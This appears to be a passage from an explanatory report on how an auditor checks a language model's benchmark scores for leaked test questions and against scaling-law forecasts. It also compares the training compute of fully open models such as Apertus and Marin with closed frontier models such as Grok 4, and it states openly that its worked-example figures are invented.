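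For the third step, the auditor chooses a procedure, such as MMLU marked by comparing the full text of the answers, and first tries it on a model with a known result. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint from the ladder study should score about 51.5%. A very different result would mean that the prompts or the scoring differ. Suppose Delphi then scores 45.3%, with a standard error of 0.4 points. (This figure and those in the next two paragraphs are invented.)

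The auditor then searches for leaked questions. Suppose the search flags 400 of the 14,042 questions, and the model gets 55% of these right but 45% of the others. Leaving out the flagged questions lowers the score from 45.3% to 45.0%. Some of the 10-point difference may arise because widely copied questions are easier. The auditor can test this with a model trained on a different corpus. Paraphrased questions that the search missed could still be raising the score on the remaining 13,642.

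Finally, the auditor compares the result with the forecast. Suppose the forecast from the smaller Delphi models was 43%, which is 2 points too low and more than sampling error can explain. To find the cause, the auditor measures the actual log-probabilities of the correct answers and puts them into the forecast's S-curve. If the curve then gives 43.2%, nearly all of the error comes from the conversion to accuracy. The conversion is a likely source of error because Marin fits the curve to other developers' models, which may have been trained on more or fewer questions like these. Part of the uncertainty about closed mixtures therefore enters even this fully open forecast. Marin can't easily avoid the problem, since its own models stay close to chance on these benchmarks below about 10²¹ FLOP.

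### The gap in scale

Apertus 70B used the most compute of the models in the table, 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a closed model in 2025 was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. That is about 80 times the compute of Apertus 70B and about 200 times that of Marin 535B.

The compute estimate for Grok 4 includes a large amount of reinforcement learning, whereas the figure for Apertus covers only pretraining. If half of Grok 4's compute went into reinforcement learning, its pretraining would have used about 40 times as much compute as that of Apertus. The Grok 4 estimate could also be several times too high or too low, and companies may have trained larger models since Grok 4 without disclosing enough for an estimate.

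Marin's loss forecast for Delphi succeeded over a factor of 300 in compute, so a company could plausibly forecast its own loss over a factor of 80. But no fully open run shows whether the same formulas hold above 10²⁵ FLOP. Larger runs may have to repeat text or rely more on synthetic text, and either could change how loss falls with compute.

Scores are harder to check with fully open models, because these models can't yet do some of the tasks on which closed models are now improving. Feuer puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. He notes that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, so outsiders can't reproduce the stage that has contributed most to recent scores.

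The evidence about data mixtures comes from even smaller models. DataDecide's largest runs used about a 700,000th of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Choosing between corpora based on its small runs gave the wrong answer for one pair in five, even when the target run was only about 50 times larger. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the best corpus at a billion parameters is still the best at frontier scale, or how many leaked questions a model of that size would memorize. Open-weight models allow some of these checks closer to frontier scale. Inkling's stated training compute of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about a 45th of the estimate for Grok 4, and anyone can measure its loss and scores, but outsiders can't search its training data.
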